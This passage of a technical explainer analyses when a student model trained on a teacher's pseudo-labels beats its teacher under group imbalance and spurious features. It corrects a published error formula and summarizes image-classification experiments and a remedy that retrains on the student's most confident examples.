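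The minority makes up a fraction $\eta_\ell$ of the teacher's $n$ labeled examples, $\eta_u$ of the $N$ unlabeled examples and $\eta_t$ of the test data. The teacher fits the labels by least squares, and the student then fits the teacher's numerical predictions the same way. The pseudo-labels stay fixed throughout.

The correct weight on every product is zero, and a teacher with unlimited labels would learn this. The actual teacher therefore relies on the background only because it fit noise in a limited sample. In the model of Garg and colleagues, by contrast, the source-trained classifier relies on the spurious feature no matter how many source labels it has.

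### The error formula

Let $\Delta_T$ be the difference between the two groups' average values on the teacher's group features, measured in standard deviations, and $\Delta_S$ the same for the student. The matrix Ξ measures how much the teacher's and student's group features overlap. In this notation, the teacher's expected squared error beyond the unavoidable label noise is

$$\sigma_y^2\frac dn\left(p_T+(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\|\Delta_T\|^2\right),$$

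and the student's is

$$\sigma_y^2\frac dn\left(1+\|\Xi\|_F^2+\big\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\Delta_T+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\Delta_S\big\|^2\right)+\mathcal E_N .$$

- The factor $\sigma_y^2d/n$ is the basic cost of estimating $d$ weights from $n$ noisy labels.
- The teacher estimates $p_T$ sets of weights, one for the core features and one for each group feature's products, and each set adds noise. The student can copy only the part of this noise that its own features can represent, which reduces $p_T$ to $1+\|\Xi\|_F^2$.
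- The term with $\eta_u-\eta_\ell$ is the cost of applying the teacher to a different mixture of groups from the one it trained on.
- The term with $\eta_t-\eta_u$ is the cost of testing the student on a different mixture from its own training data. It matters only if the student shares the teacher's group features.
- $\mathcal E_N$ is the error from having a limited number of pseudo-labels. It is proportional to $d/N$ and vanishes as $N$ grows.

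If the two models have identical features, the formulas agree and the student gains nothing, regardless of the unlabeled data. This is self-training with least squares and numerical pseudo-labels.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the student always gains if the fractions $\eta_u$ and $\eta_\ell$ are equal and there are enough pseudo-labels, and that it gains more when its group features overlap less with the teacher's. (The proof also needs $\|\Xi\Delta_S\|\le\|\Delta_T\|$, which their definitions don't guarantee.) If the fractions differ and the features don't overlap, the student's error grows in proportion to $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$. More pseudo-labels can't remove this error because they all come from the same imperfect teacher.

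The mismatch matters because a fitted line is most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to. The errors in the teacher's weights on the core features and on the products tend to cancel at the average typicality of its labeled data. A student without the teacher's group features can learn only the teacher's average behavior on the unlabeled data. The errors still cancel if the unlabeled data has the same mixture of groups as the labeled data, but otherwise some of them end up in the student's weights on the core features.

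### A problem with the formula

The printed formula doesn't quite describe two groups. The error on a balanced test set has to be the average of the majority and minority errors. With $\eta_\ell=0.05$, the teacher's mismatch term is $0.0025\|\Delta_T\|^2$ on the majority and $0.9025\|\Delta_T\|^2$ on the minority, which average to $0.4525\|\Delta_T\|^2$, but the formula gives $0.2025\|\Delta_T\|^2$. The proof uses $\eta^2$ where two groups would give $\eta$, which amounts to treating the group feature as a single Gaussian whose mean depends on $\eta$.

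The table compares the printed formula with a recalculation for two actual groups. The teacher has one group feature, on which the groups differ by about three standard deviations ($\|\Delta_T\|^2=10$). The student's group features don't overlap with the teacher's and don't distinguish the groups. Pseudo-labels are unlimited, the test set is balanced, and errors are in units of $\sigma_y^2d/n$.

| Minority in labeled data | Minority in unlabeled data | Teacher, printed | Student, printed | Teacher, recalculated | Student, recalculated |
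|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The main conclusion still holds, since the gain shrinks as the fractions move apart. But the recalculation changes the claim that the student can end up worse than its teacher. Liu and colleagues give the example of $\eta_\ell=0.4$ and $\eta_u=0.1$, where the printed formula predicts a loss for well-separated groups. In the recalculation, the student gains in this example however far apart the groups are.

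Both versions are also approximations, accurate only when there are many more labeled examples than features. Even without group features, the standard error of least squares in this limit is $\sigma_y^2d/(n-d)$, not $\sigma_y^2d/n$.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) report in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that students often do worse than their teachers when the data distribution shifts. The toy example above shows one way this could happen, when the teacher's mistakes systematically follow the background. The regression model doesn't cover that case.

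### Why balanced data can help in one theory and hurt in the other

Chen and colleagues prove that self-training removes a spurious feature if, among other conditions, the feature is independent of the label in the target domain. In the cow and camel example, that means $\eta_u=0.5$. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, this balanced case gives the student its smallest gain when the teacher was trained on 5% minority examples.

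Part of the explanation is that the two papers measure different things. Chen and colleagues track the weight on the spurious feature, whereas Liu and colleagues track the student's total error relative to the teacher's. In the second row of the table, the student doesn't use the teacher's group feature, and its error is the same on both groups. It is still less accurate than the student in the first row, because the teacher's mistakes have distorted its weights on the core features. Similarly, according to an appendix to the paper, when the two models' group features don't overlap, balanced unlabeled data equalizes the student's errors on the two groups even if the teacher's training data was imbalanced. A student can therefore stop relying on a spurious feature and still gain less over its teacher.

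The other part is whether the pseudo-labels change during training. In the toy example, the teacher labels 96.5% of the unlabeled photographs correctly when 5% of them have an unusual background, but only 65% when half do. Weak-to-strong training keeps these labels fixed. Chen and colleagues instead relabel after every step, so a pseudo-label can change from wrong to right as the spurious weight shrinks.

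Relabeling alone would not help in the regression model, though, because refitting the student to its own numerical predictions returns the same weights, as with the soft labels discussed earlier. Unlike least squares on those predictions, the loss of Chen and colleagues also rewards scores far from zero.

### Experiments with ten pairs of models

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ, a set of faces where age correlates with gender, and ImageNet-9, where nine kinds of object correlate with their backgrounds. They built the fourth, BG-COCO, by combining cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones. They formed ten teacher–student pairs from five pretrained backbones, including CLIP and DINOv2, with the more accurate model in each pair as the student. They trained only the classification heads, and all test sets were balanced.

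The researchers ran two sets of experiments, one with balanced labeled data for the teacher and one with the dataset's original imbalance. In both, they increased the minority fraction of the unlabeled data while keeping the total amount of unlabeled data fixed. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the predicted direction, with the count for worst-group accuracy in brackets. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

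| Dataset | Original minority fraction | Balanced teacher: gain rose | Imbalanced teacher: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 (10) | 7 (8) |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 (9) | 8 (7) |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 (10) | 8 (7) |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 | 9 |

The result for imbalanced teachers is more informative because the theory's prediction is harder to guess. It predicts that balanced unlabeled data reduces the student's gain when the teacher is imbalanced, even though the same data helps when the teacher is balanced. The gain in average accuracy was smaller with balanced data in 32 of 40 cases. When the unlabeled data had the original imbalance, the average gain over the ten pairs was positive on all four datasets.

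This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, although the ten pairs share five backbones and so aren't independent tests. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because real teachers trained on imbalanced data may rely on the background systematically, which would also make their labels worse as the share of minority images grows. Giving the teacher much more labeled data with the same imbalance could help separate the explanations, since in the theory the teacher's error shrinks toward zero as its labeled data grows.

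### Retraining on confident examples

The proposed remedy adds a second round of training:

1. Train the student on all the teacher's pseudo-labels.
2. Keep the fraction $p$ of unlabeled examples on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on the teacher's labels for these examples, using generalized cross-entropy.

If the student gives probability $P$ to the pseudo-label, this loss is

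$$\frac{1-P^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the usual log-loss. For larger $q$, its gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by $P^q$, so labels to which the student assigns low probability have less influence. With $q=0.7$, a label with probability 90% keeps 93% of its usual gradient, while one with probability 5% keeps 12%.

Liu and colleagues paired balanced labeled data with imbalanced unlabeled data, and also tested the reverse. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and direction of mismatch. The figures below are mean relative improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so an increase from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as 10%.

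| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | – |

The largest improvement, 32% in worst-group accuracy, came on Waterbirds with an imbalanced teacher and balanced unlabeled data. This is surprising because the most confident examples there came almost entirely from the majority group. Selecting them partly restores the source correlation, which increased reliance on the background in the earlier confidence-threshold calculation. But the teacher labeled nearly all of them correctly, and removing the wrong labels apparently helped more than losing the minority examples hurt. Using all the examples instead of just the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while replacing generalized cross-entropy with log-loss lowered it by only 2.4.

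The remedy needs no group labels for training, but the user must still choose $p$ and $q$. Liu and colleagues searched over several values and, when they needed a validation set, took it from the balanced test data. They also capped $p$ at 0.6 when the teacher was imbalanced and the unlabeled data balanced, so a user would need to know which kind of mismatch is present. If the search used true labels from balanced data, a user without such labels might see smaller gains.

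Burns and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, an extra loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they differ from the teacher's labels. This loss is closely related to entropy minimization, so it adds a form of self-training. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On Waterbirds, however, its relative improvements were 3 to 6 percentage points smaller than those from retraining on confident examples.

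### Shortcuts in ordinary distillation

Distillation usually runs in the other direction, from a larger teacher to a smaller student. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which distillation lowered accuracy on minority groups. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares the effects of artificial shortcuts in a teacher's training data, using skin images and chest X-rays. The most easily identifiable shortcuts caused the most harm, so the paper recommends removing them first. This is consistent with the language-model tests, where students copied the teacher's mistakes fastest when something as simple as prompt length predicted them.
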